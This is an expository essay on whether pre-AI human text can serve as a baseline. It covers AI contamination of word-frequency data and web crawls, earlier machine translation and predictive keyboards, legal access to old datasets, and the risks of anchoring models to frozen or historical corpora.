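Researchers have already lost one tool for measuring language change. The dataset wordfreq gave word frequencies in more than 40 languages. It drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, according to 404 Media. A list based on Wikipedia alone would poorly represent language outside encyclopedias, according to ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.5*. By that version, wordfreq could rank nearly 400,000 English words.

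Robyn Speer, who created wordfreq, announced in 2024 that she would stop updating it, so its data ends in 2021. Her *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives several reasons. AI text on the web had skewed the word counts. Twitter (now X) no longer offered its raw data, and Reddit sold its archives at a price that Speer said only OpenAI would pay. She also no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI or that people could confuse with it. Even a perfect filter for AI text would therefore not have been enough to keep wordfreq up to date.

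It might seem possible to subtract AI's contribution from new word counts. If a word occurs $q$ times per million words, AI writes a share $a$ of the text, and AI uses the word $m$ times per million, then people use it

$$h = \frac{q-am}{1-a}$$

times per million. Suppose that people used a word 10 times per million in 2021, that it now occurs 19 times per million, and that AI uses it 40 times. If AI writes 10% of the text, people now use the word about 17 times per million, so it has become much more popular. If AI writes 33%, people use it about 9 times, so it has become slightly less popular. Those two shares are the estimates for English web pages in summer 2026 by Bestvater and colleagues and by Visokay and colleagues. Until researchers can explain the gap between them, they may not even know whether people are using a word more or less.

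Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. The podcast study by Yakura and colleagues suggests that this view is too pessimistic about speech, but the study covered only English and tested far fewer words than wordfreq recorded. A comparable substitute may be much harder to build for most of wordfreq's other languages.

### Evidence of what people wrote and knew

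Old originals can also settle questions that chatbots get wrong. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant remembered that AutoSketch, an MS-DOS drawing program, had a built-in game of Connect Four. Chatbots gave various wrong answers about it, and a web search found nothing. Another participant found a copy of the original disk, searched it for the word "game", and found the instructions. If the chatbots' guesses had been published, people searching later might have treated them as sources, but the disk would still have contained the right answer.

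Such evidence is useful only if its date is reliable. Anyone can change the date recorded in a computer file, so an old date does not prove that the text is old. A cryptographic timestamp is harder to fake. Someone calculates a short code from the file and publishes it, and anyone can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the file existed when the code was published and has not changed since. One participant in the discussion wished that people had done this for all available data around 2015. Printed books offer similar protection, because a forger would have to replace copies in many places. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* makes the same point about print runs from before 2022.

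A writer's older work can help in disputes about authorship. If a reader takes em dashes as a sign of AI, an author could point to a book she wrote in 2015 that is full of them. This would show that the habit is her own, though she could still have used AI for the new text.

### Do early collectors have an unfair advantage?

If old human text is important for training, companies that collected it early have data that newcomers may be unable to buy. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues make this argument in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, published in a digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. They point out that email, messaging, grammar-checking and photo-storage services hold large private collections from before 2022, which outsiders could never crawl. Meanwhile, successful AI companies fill the web with text that newcomers would have to filter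 out.

Established companies also have millions of users who rate answers or pick the better of two. These judgements help developers tune the next model and can also serve as training data. A newcomer needs a good product to attract enough users, but it needs those users to make the product good. Burden and colleagues call this a lock-out effect.

Their case for the value of old data depends on how much harm AI text does, which is still uncertain. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* that Chiodo himself said the extent of the problem was unclear, though he expected that if it proved serious, cleaning up the data would be very expensive and probably impossible.

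Newcomers can also obtain plenty of old public text, including Common Crawl's early crawls. Willison's *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* describes Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of over 2 trillion tokens, 46% of them from public-domain books, newspapers and similar sources. Information Today reports that Harvard University is releasing nearly a million old books in 254 languages to AI researchers.

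Filtering newer pages helps too. If a detector caught 72% of the AI pages in the August 2026 crawl and wrongly removed 4.5% of the human ones, the AI share of English pages would fall from about 33% to about 12.5%. A newcomer would still have worse data than a company with its own archive, but for public web text the disadvantage looks manageable. The argument that old archives give companies an advantage is stronger for private messages and for sites such as Reddit that have stopped giving their archives away. Having many users may well be a larger advantage than having old data, and it would exist even if old data had no special value.

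Burden and colleagues consider three routes under European Union competition law:

- Authorities can act against restrictive agreements, such as a contract that forbids a data owner to license its collection to anyone else.
- They can block a merger or approve it on the condition that the companies open their datasets to others.
- A newcomer can claim that a dominant company is abusing its position by refusing access. It must prove that the company is dominant, that the refusal hinders others, and that nothing justifies it.

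Abuse claims would cover most disputes over access to data, but they are slow and hard to prove, and the company holding the data can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in its defence. Even a successful claim would not settle what access means in practice. Germany introduced a rule for claims to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has yet to prove effective. They suspect that start-ups would rather work with a large technology company than spend years suing it.

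They therefore suggest that the law could require companies to share clean datasets for reasonable payment, or require popular AI platforms to let competitors offer their models there and collect feedback from users. They also suggest a public "data trustee", which could store surviving data from before 2022 and add later material that it can verify. Commercial developers would pay fees to cover its upkeep and possibly reward data contributors, while non-commercial researchers might have free access.

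These remedies also carry risks. A central store could leak private information, and someone who broke in could deliberately contaminate it. It would also have to remain trustworthy for decades. One safeguard is federated learning, in which a model trains on the data where it is stored and only the model updates leave. But the people who wrote the private messages that would help newcomers most never agreed to share them. Requiring one company to give others access could make that problem worse, even if it made competition fairer.

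### Where the comparison with steel fails

The comparison with steel is misleading about the future. Radiation from human sources peaked in 1963, when it added about 4% to natural background levels. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that year to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and by 2008 the addition had fallen to about 0.2%. New steel is now clean enough for most sensitive instruments. AI text's share of web pages, however, is still rising. Radioactive atoms also decay by themselves, while an AI-written page can stay online for as long as someone hosts it.

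Once someone builds a detector from a piece of old steel, nobody else can use that piece, but any number of developers can copy the same archive. Old text is scarce mainly because of copyright, privacy and companies' decisions about access. Destructive scanning is an exception, because it removes a printed copy from circulation and may leave only a private digital one. That loss would matter for a book with few surviving copies, though hardly for a common textbook. Anthropic told Sataua that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

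Text from 2021 falls further behind current facts and language every year, unlike old steel, which still shields instruments just as well. The right age for text therefore depends on its use. A university testing an AI-text detector may need essays written just before ChatGPT's release, while a developer looking for rare words might do well with books from 1900.

The comparison with steel is weakest when it comes to testing for purity. A physicist can use a radiation counter to measure how radioactive a piece of steel is, whatever the seller claims. A text contains no such physical trace of its author, so a reader has to infer who wrote it from its wording or its history. Collectors use the date as a shortcut, assuming that people wrote older text without help from machines, which was not always true.

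## Whether human culture before AI was uncontaminated

The comparison with old steel assumes that human culture was once uncontaminated. Some critics object that culture was never free of machines or outside influence, so AI has nothing pure to contaminate. An essay on the technology site Stuff (2026) makes part of this objection, that nobody's language is entirely their own and that people have long used machines to communicate. It also describes predictive language tools as a threat to human creativity, so someone can accept this history and still worry about AI.

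The objection combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that machines already wrote and edited text before 2022. The second is that search rankings, advertising and unequal access determined what people published and what archives kept. The third is that cultures have always mixed, so none has ever been pure.

### Machine translation on the early web

Most of the documented machine-generated text on the old web is translation, which has been free online since late 1997. By 2011, researchers at Google were worried that their translation system would learn from its own output. The system learned from pairs of web pages that appeared to be translations of each other. If a program had written one of the pages, the next version of the system would pick up that program's mistakes.

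Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the code of web pages for automatic translation plug-ins to estimate how much paired text was machine-translated. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the paired text in Tagalog and English, 44.5% in Hindi and English, and 41.9% in Galician and English. These were the three worst cases, and the figures do not cover Tagalog pages without an English counterpart. But the search missed machine translation that someone had pasted in by hand.

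Their solution was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the translations. For each sentence, the program produces 100 possible translations. A secret formula turns each one into a string of 0s and 1s that looks random, and the program favours a good translation with many 1s. In other text, about half the digits are 1s. If a page yields 1,000 digits and 550 of them are 1s, Google could leave it out of its training data, because chance would produce that many 1s in fewer than one in 1,000 such pages. The formula works on runs of three to five words, so changing one word affects only a few digits.

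Taori and Hashimoto write that Google's researchers started watermarking their output, though the 2011 paper describes tests of the method, not a feature of Google Translate. Either way, the researchers had recognised the danger of recursive training eleven years before ChatGPT.

Later crawls suggest that the problem grew. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched sentences with the same meaning across 90 languages, using Common Crawl data from December 2017 to February 2020. Of the 6.4 billion different sentences they collected, 57% had versions in at least three languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, with the average on an automatic quality score falling from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines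 produced most of the translations of sentences that appear in many languages.

Those translations are especially common in languages with little text online. In the ten smallest languages, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. The researchers infer that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in small languages that translation programs support. But they could not calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest languages because nobody had published the total amount of text. The software that matched the sentences is also biased toward machine translations over human ones, which may have inflated the result.

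Widely translated sentences were also more likely to be conversation or opinion, which made up 40% of English sentences with versions in eight or more languages, compared with 22.5% of those with only one translation. Most of the 100 conversation and opinion sentences that the researchers looked up came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The researchers suspect that people wrote these articles in English and had them translated to earn advertising money. If so, a 2019 web archive in a small language may contain a lot of filler translated from English and much less that its speakers wrote themselves.

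Some English text had also passed through machines. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a filtered 2019 web crawl that Google used to train its T5 model. Its largest source was Google's patent search website, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than 10% of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the translated share, because some of these offices also accept an English version from the applicant. For some older patents, software had converted scanned pages to text, with spelling errors and missing words, before another program translated it. This is good evidence that C4 contained machine-produced text, but it doesn't show that there was much of it, because patents are only part of C4.

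### Suggestions from the keyboard

Machines also influenced what people typed themselves. By 2020, both iPhones and Android phones suggested words by default. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard showed three suggested words for some captions and none for others. The researchers counted a word as unpredictable if the keyboard would not have suggested it before the person typed its first letter, whether or not the suggestions were visible.

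Captions contained an average of 6.7 unpredictable words when written without suggestions and 5.6 when written with them. Those written with suggestions were also slightly shorter, averaging 13.9 words instead of 14.6. Arnold and colleagues think people sometimes skipped a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the screen and leave out "green". Someone might also accept "man" when they would otherwise have written "baseball player".

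The effect is roughly one word per caption, and it may be smaller on real phones. The experimental keyboard was trained on photo captions, which made it unusually well suited to the task, and the researchers do not claim that commercial keyboards influence people as much. The experiment compared writing with and without suggestions, not unaided writing before and after using them, so it provides little evidence about lasting habits. Still, a collection of text messages from 2019 probably contains some wording that people chose because a program suggested it.

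### What the archives left out

Whether machines or people wrote a page, it had to reach an archive before anyone could train on it. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer about how they choose pages. Since 2017 they have relied mostly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily links lead to a site $x$:

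$$H(x) = \sum_{y \ne x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links on the shortest route from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that 3 others link to directly and 20 more reach in two steps scores 3 + 20/2 = 13, before counting anything further away. A higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit the site and to copy more of its pages.

Common Crawl's staff say they do not copy the whole web. Each crawl stops at about three billion pages, partly because they expect lower-ranked pages to contain more junk. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and the *New York Times* now does too. Most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States, where multilingual sites tend to serve their English version. Baack concludes that communities with little presence online are less likely to appear. This follows from how the ranking works, but he did not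 measure the size of the gap.

Developers then narrow the selection with filters. To make Pile-CC, a widely used collection, its creators trained a classifier on pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and kept the Common Crawl pages that resembled them. Reddit's users, whom Baack calls largely homogeneous, thus helped define good writing for models that other people would use.

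C4's creators deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the deleted pages by subject and found that only 31% were in groups mainly about sex. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. They estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

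After all the filters, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. Dodge and colleagues' figures imply that it would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so the list explains only part of the shortage. People may have published less in the dialect, or published it on sites that Common Crawl did not reach. Other filters may have removed it, such as the rule that dropped lines without closing punctuation. The classifier may also have missed the dialect in longer texts, since it was trained on tweets.

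There is less evidence on how money and rankings changed what people wrote in the first place. Website owners were writing for search engines and advertisers long before 2022, and the articles on boat ownership are probably an example. But Baack studied what the collections kept, as did Dodge and colleagues, and neither study measured how people would have written without those incentives.

### Traditions that are younger than they look

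The claim that cultures were never pure is older than the web. In *The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1984), historians examined customs that people believed to be ancient. Hobsbawm's introduction, *Inventing Traditions* (online edition, 2014), begins with the ceremonies of the British monarchy, whose modern form dates from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He writes that traditions that seem old are often recent and sometimes invented. Other chapters cover the Scottish Highlands, Wales and Victorian India.

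In his chapter on colonial Africa, Terence Ranger argued that colonial officials who wrote down "customary law" turned flexible practices into fixed rules and then treated those rules as ancient. Someone later reading these records in an archive might take them as evidence of precolonial African custom, although colonial rule had produced much of their content.

Critics found a similar problem in salvage ethnography, the effort to record the customs of peoples whom anthropologists expected to disappear. Collectors, working mostly in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, looked for what seemed old and often ignored signs of contact with outsiders. The photographer Edward Curtis removed a clock from a picture he had taken inside a Piegan lodge. An archivist who deleted every page from 2019 with a trace of machine help would make the same mistake, because people in 2019 used spellcheckers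 and translation programs.

In *The Predicament of Culture* (1988), the historian James Clifford questioned the idea that a people is authentic only while it remains untouched by outsiders. He described a 1977 trial in which the Mashpee of Cape Cod had to show they were still a tribe to claim land. They had intermarried with outsiders and adopted Christianity, and the jury decided largely against them. Clifford saw such mixing as part of how a people survives. By the same reasoning, someone who writes with AI in 2026 still belongs to human culture, and their work is not automatically less authentic than a blog post from 2019.

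Records with known dates are still useful, even though these arguments count against calling old text pure. Historians needed surviving records from before royal ceremonies took their modern form to show that the ceremonies were recent. Those records also came from a mixed and changing culture, but they worked as a baseline because their makers could not have been influenced by what came later.

### Independent of AI, not pure

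A control group in a drug trial works the same way. It has to be independent of the drug, but everyone in the trial may drink coffee. Researchers can still measure what the drug does as long as both groups drink similar amounts. Similarly, Visokay and colleagues needed old web pages with very little text that language models had written or revised. Their method does not require those pages to be free of older machine translation, and their near-zero estimates for early crawls do not show that they were.

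An illustration shows what older machine text does to a measurement. Take again the imaginary word that people use 10 times per million words and an AI model uses 40 times, and suppose that translation programs use it 20 times. If the old record has a count of $b$ and the model then writes a share $a$ of the text, the new count is $40a + (1-a)b$, so the count rises by

$$a(40 - b).$$

The table takes $a$ as 30% and assumes that people do not change how they write.

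| Old record | Count before AI | Count after AI | Rise caused by AI | Excess over human usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine text | 10 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% machine translation | 11 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 50% machine translation | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

In every row, comparing the two counts shows the rise that AI caused. In the first row alone, it also shows how far the record has moved from unaided human usage. A researcher with an impure baseline can therefore say what AI has changed since 2021, but not how people would write without any machines.

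This works only if the other influences stay constant, which may not hold when newspapers block crawlers. Suppose newspapers supply a fifth of the crawled text and use a word 5 times per million words, while everyone else uses it 10 times. The overall rate is 9. If all the newspapers then block the crawler, the rate rises to 10 although nobody has changed how they write. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same sites over time, but only sites the crawler can still reach.

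If a website replaces its old machine translation program with a language model, an AI detector may flag the new translation but not the old one. The measured share of AI text then rises even though no person wrote either version. In small languages with many translated pages, some of the growth in AI text may come from such replacements.

### Why precedents do not settle the matter

Even if AI is one more influence among many, it could be a much larger one. The keyboard suggestions changed roughly one word per caption. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied about half of the text that Indian participants wrote with its suggestions. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but a tool that drafts whole paragraphs leaves less of the wording to the writer.

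AI text has also spread quickly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages grew by 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, and about 40 times as fast after January 2025. Machine translation, by contrast, had been accumulating on the web for more than twenty years by the end of the period Thompson and colleagues' data covers. A fast change gives writers, teachers and publishers less time to decide which parts of it to keep.

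It matters, too, whether the influences come from one source or many. Suppose that 100 unrelated influences each push the use of a word up or down by a typical amount $\delta$, and all carry equal weight. Because many of them cancel out, the average push is only about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{\delta}{10}.$$

If all 100 copy the same model, the push is $\delta$. A world that relies on a few chatbots with similar habits would be closer to this case, while cultures that borrowed from many neighbours were probably closer to the first.

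But school textbooks and national broadcasters were also common sources, and they may have narrowed regional speech more than chatbots have so far. In small languages, mass translation from English was already a common source before 2020. The case that AI is different is therefore stronger for English than for the languages where Thompson and colleagues found the most machine translation. Making that case also requires measurements of each influence, and most of these measurements do not exist.

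### Which uses of old text survive the objection

Measuring change is still the most defensible use of pre-AI text. Text from before ChatGPT remains a good baseline for ChatGPT's effect on the kinds of writing that archives kept, but a poor one for the writing of groups they left out. C4, for example, contains so little written African American English that a researcher could hardly use it to find out whether AI has changed it.

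Gaps in the archive matter more for anchoring than its impurities do. A developer who wants a model to keep rare words and views needs text that contains them, and a spelling suggestion the writer accepted in 2019 does little harm. But no amount of old web text can restore a dialect that the crawler missed or a filter deleted. In small languages the impurities matter too, because a developer could anchor a model to poor translations of English articles, believing that speakers of the language had written them.

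The objection that human culture was already contaminated before AI is strongest against using old text as a standard for judging change. The web of 2021 reflected the choices of advertisers, search engines and the people with the best access to publishing, so its age gives it no special authority. But people do not need a pure past to object to a change. The Scots word "ashet", a large serving dish, came from French. If a writing tool replaces it with "platter", a Scots speaker can still object simply because she wants to keep using "ashet".

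## What goes wrong when new models are tied to old text

Developers can train or anchor later models on a frozen corpus, a body of text fixed at a past date. The risk is cultural anachronism, which is present-day output that reflects the facts, language or norms of an earlier period. A Scots speaker who wants to keep the word "ashet" might welcome a model trained heavily on old books, but someone who has spent ten years persuading newspapers to drop an insulting name for her illness probably would not.

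Outdated facts are the easiest problem to notice. If the corpus ends in 2021, for example, the model may name officials who have since left office. The corpus also affects how often the model brings up a subject. A model anchored to 2020 and 2021, when "vaccine" surged in podcasts, might mention vaccines more than people now do. Outdated norms are harder to spot. A model can pick them up from stories in which, for example, the surgeon is always a man.

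Vocabulary and style can affect a model's test score even when the subject is timeless. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing scenes that needed modern knowledge hardly changed most models' scores. The researchers then had a modern AI model rewrite some of the remaining scenes in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while the researchers' own model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, rose from 36% to 40%. The rewriting can't simply have made the test harder, because the scores moved in opposite directions.

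### Why newer tuning data may not be enough

A developer might pretrain a model on old text and hope to update it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works. The researchers pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the C4 web corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on dated examples from news, Twitter and science, one year at a time, and tested it on every year.

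Scores fell by 2.84 points on average for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test, and by 0.41 points for each year between pretraining and the test. The pretraining loss is small, but it remained even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test. If it is steady, a pretraining corpus that is nine years out of date would lower scores by about 3.7 points. Newer models also did worse on tests from the Obama years, although the loss was steeper when the test was more recent than the model. Models with only 20 million parameters showed no consistent effect of pretraining age. Larger models may be more sensitive to dates, but two sizes are too few to predict the effect in the much larger models people use now.

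A model can also give outdated facts even when its training data included newer ones. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each of which had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The training data of Meta's LLaMA-2 ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too little about the most recent years.

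Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much an answer's wording overlapped with the correct answer. The largest LLaMA-2 model scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five sample questions to the prompt raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 without a date in the prompt. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older standard collection, instead shifted the year for which the model scored best to 2017, so tuning data can itself make a model's answers outdated.

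Both results make sense if fine-tuning mostly changes which parts of its existing knowledge a model uses. Zhao and colleagues picked questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, to avoid teaching it to guess. Such fine-tuning can't make up for text that pretraining left out. They also tested only short factual answers in English, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning updates norms as easily. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) continues the research on controlling a model's date through prompts.

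### Value lock

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models preserves older, less inclusive ways of understanding people. They argue that social movements change language to challenge the dominant account of events. A model trained before such a change keeps producing the older account. If people use that model to draft articles and letters, they help keep the older account in circulation.

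Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia covered more shootings of Black people, and its editors wrote the articles sooner after the events. They also created and updated articles about earlier shootings and police brutality. A corpus frozen before the movement would lack the new events and have outdated accounts of the earlier ones.

Newer text doesn't guarantee a fair account either. Bender and colleagues point out that news organisations often ignore peaceful protests, so a movement with little coverage may leave almost nothing for a model to learn from.

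They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Retraining for every year has since proved possible at a modest scale. *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, proposes a series of models for successive points in time instead of updating one old model. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. But frequent retraining does not help if the developer deliberately gives heavy weight to text from 2021 each time.

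The value-lock argument is based on how social movements change language and how models are trained. Bender and colleagues did not measure whether any model had held back such a change. To see how it could happen, suppose old text uses "chairman" 90% of the time and "chair" 10%, while current text uses "chairman" 30% of the time and "chair" 70%. A model trained on equal parts of both gives "chairman" a probability of 60%. If it always picks the more likely word, it writes "chairman" every time, even though current text usually uses "chair".

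Tying a model to a frozen corpus favours older usage, whether or not that usage was better. Old text may be less inclusive than new text, but cultures can also become harsher, and a corpus from before such a change would preserve the kinder usage.

### Models trained only on the past

Some researchers want a model to be out of date. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight from a modern model. They therefore built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, each trained only on text from before its cutoff. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that asking a model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff is unreliable, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question.

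Several other models trained on historical text appeared in 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM, the model in the baking example, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model for Classical Chinese. Its developers used a language model to help date the books.

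These models can reproduce the outlook of their period. The Hacker News comment *On what data is it trained?* quotes the project description of Ranke-4B, in which the 1913 version names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions as the gravest dangers to peace. The commenter objects that text from before 1913 includes far older writing, so it is unclear why the model should represent 1913. A cutoff is only the latest date the corpus should contain. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so a typical passage is decades older than its cutoff. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* observes that ordinary chatbots are also partly historical, because they learn from Victorian advertisements and medieval Persian poetry as well as Reddit.

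Such models represent only part of the past. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard's library, with more American publications than others. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning that gaps in what archives kept and digitised can lead these models to reproduce colonial hierarchies.

### How the present leaks in

Even with these precautions, later text gets in. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It could also give details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that a catalogue may misdate a modern document, or an old book may have a recent introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals and other series. The catalogue dated every volume by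 the year its series began.

Transcription can cause leaks too. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for turning scanned pages into text sometimes insert present-day facts, so they used older software instead, even though it makes more mistakes.

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with questions about historical events. One tuned version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6% of the events after its 1913 cutoff, but only 20.3% of the events before it. A model this inaccurate about its own period would show few signs of leaks even if its training data included a fair amount of later text. The researchers also say that later social values are harder to detect than later facts, because someone has to draw out and judge specific answers.

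AI can also influence these models when developers tune them for conversation. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that AI feedback made talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after this training.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a historical source passage and a small set of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote most of the initial questions, and AI judges helped choose which examples to keep. Modern preferences may therefore have influenced the selection even though the words were old.

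These models remain useful when knowledge of later events would bias the result. Financial researchers want forecasts from models that have not seen the outcome, and historians can use them to study how the meanings of words changed during industrialisation. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could learn Python from examples. The models solved only very simple problems, such as decoding a cipher by changing a plus to a minus.

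Restricting a general assistant to old text makes it considerably less capable. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half the gap. They suspect that poor transcription and different subject matter explain some of the rest. In a controlled experiment, training on uncorrected machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts.

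### How far behind the output falls

Most developers would use old text for only part of the training mix. Suppose, as an illustration, that usage changes by $r$ each year and currently stands at $x$. If a share $w$ of the training weight is $T$ years old and the rest is current, the mix averages

$$w(x-rT) + (1-w)x = x - r\,wT.$$

This was the usual level $wT$ years ago. With $w$ at 0.5 and $T$ at 10, the output lags by five years on average. The corpus gets older every year, so if its weight stays at 0.5, the lag grows by six months a year. The lag is longer still if earlier models that were already behind wrote some of the "current" text.

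In return, the old text limits AI-driven drift. In the loop described earlier, people write 65% of new text, tuning moves each model by $\delta$, and people and models can drift together without limit. Now give the frozen corpus a share $w$ of every training set. In the long run, people and model agree at some distance $D$ from the old usage. The training mix averages $(1-w)D$ and tuning adds $\delta$, so

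$$D = (1-w)D + \delta, \quad\text{which gives}\quad D = \frac{\delta}{w}.$$

The same anchor also holds back changes that people want. Suppose people adopt a new usage for their own reasons and keep to it, while tuning pushes in neither direction. The model learns from them, from the frozen corpus and from earlier models that had only partly adopted the change. The fraction $m$ of the change that the model eventually adopts satisfies

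$$m = (1-w)(0.65 + 0.35m).$$

| Weight of the frozen corpus | Limit on AI-driven drift | Part of a chosen change the model adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10δ | 85% |
| 0.25 | 4δ | 66% |
| 0.5 | 2δ | 39% |

Every increase in the weight reduces both kinds of change. The last column also assumes that people keep to their new usage. If they instead drift towards the model and nothing else sustains the change, the frozen corpus eventually pulls everyone back to the old usage.

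A developer might want to apply the anchor only to changes that AI caused, but cannot identify those changes from the text alone. Suppose two expressions rise from 10 to 20 uses per million words between 2021 and 2031, one because chatbots use it often and the other because wheelchair users asked writers to use it. Any rule based on those counts has to treat them the same way.

Some changes in language come from both AI and human choice. Podcasters, for example, may have dropped "delve" to avoid sounding like ChatGPT. A model anchored to text from 2021 would use the word more than those podcasters now do, reversing a change they may have chosen.

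### Keeping old text without its defaults

If every training document carried a date, a model could learn which usage belongs to which period, and an operator could ask for current usage. The prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried worked somewhat like this even without dated training documents. However, date labels would repeat any mistakes in the catalogues, as with the journals in TypewriterLM's corpus. They would also sort changes only by year, so a request for the usage of 2026 would bring back AI-driven drift along with the changes people chose.

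Retrieval, in which a program finds current documents and adds them to the prompt, is better suited to facts. A recent page can supply the name of a new minister. Retrieval is less likely to change the assumptions in a story about a surgeon, because the request may not prompt a search. Some retrieved pages will also contain AI text. Zhao and colleagues mention retrieval as a way to update a model's knowledge but did not test it against their own methods.

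Developers could avoid the problem by training only on current text and using old text to measure change. They would compare each model's output with usage from 2021 and correct the shifts that people object to. For style and norms, this is probably the best use of old text, because people can judge each change separately. But old text can't help preserve rare words and facts if it is left out of training. A developer who adds a botany book from 1900 to the training data for its local plant names also adds its author's opinions, unless someone edits them out.

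Newly gathered human work could supply current norms without the lag. Bender and colleagues recommend choosing what goes into a dataset, seeking out communities with little presence online, and collecting only as much as developers can document. They suggest oral histories as one model. But contributors may already have picked up habits from AI, and developers would need a way to verify that the work was human.

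Quantity is another obstacle. Luo and colleagues call their 54 billion tokens small by modern standards, yet 1,000 people each writing 1,000 words a day would need more than a century to produce that much. Tuning requires far less text. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 questions, and Luo and colleagues tuned one version of TypewriterLM on about 1,000 examples. A few thousand new examples might move a model towards current norms if its pretraining included enough recent text. Bender and colleagues caution that developers would still have to find texts that capture a new way of describing events, and then test whether the tuned model reflects how the new description challenges the old one.

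## Which human reference points could remain

A frozen corpus becomes more outdated every year, so researchers and developers also need newer material from people. Any new source must serve at least one of the three purposes of a human baseline: anchoring a model, measuring change, and judging whether a change is welcome. Only living people can make that judgment, and researchers often reach them through paid online surveys, which AI can also fill in.

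### Paid survey-takers

Crowd workers are people who do small paid tasks online, such as rating chatbot answers or completing surveys. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for 33% to 46% of 46 summaries of medical abstracts. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from 20% to 61%. Summarising is also tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the share may be lower for other tasks. In the follow-up study *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

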